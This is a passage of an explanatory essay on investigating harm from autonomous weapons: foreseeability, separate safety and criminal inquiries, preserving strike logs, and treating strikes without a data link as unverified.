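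AI makes it harder to determine what people knew. According to an article in Just Security, investigators must decide whether someone could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the harm. With autonomous weapons, the relevant decisions may be made long before the harm occurs, by engineers as well as officers. The article recommends that investigators not only ask whether an individual committed a war crime but also look for breaches by the state and system-wide failures, such as poor training, inadequate testing or too much reliance on one kind of data.

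After the lorry strike, a criminal investigator might close the case on learning that the order named rocket launchers. A safety investigator would go on to ask why the software classified pipes as launch tubes and which other units were using it. The US Air Force separates these tasks after aircraft accidents. Its safety boards can promise some witnesses confidentiality so that they speak openly, while a separate board produces a public report. If an army copied this system for AI weapons, both inquiries should receive the original logs, because confidentiality is meant to protect testimony, not the machine's data.

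However, no inquiry will begin if the brigade never learns that it killed a civilian. The drone sent back no image, and the wreck lies behind enemy lines. The army should therefore treat every strike without a link as unverified until someone has checked it, using later reconnaissance, reports from the other side or claims from families. If the army chose a weapon that could not preserve evidence, the missing record could count against the state in a compensation claim, as the inadequate explanation did in the Dutch case over Chora, but it should not count against the commander in a criminal trial, where prosecutors must still prove guilt.
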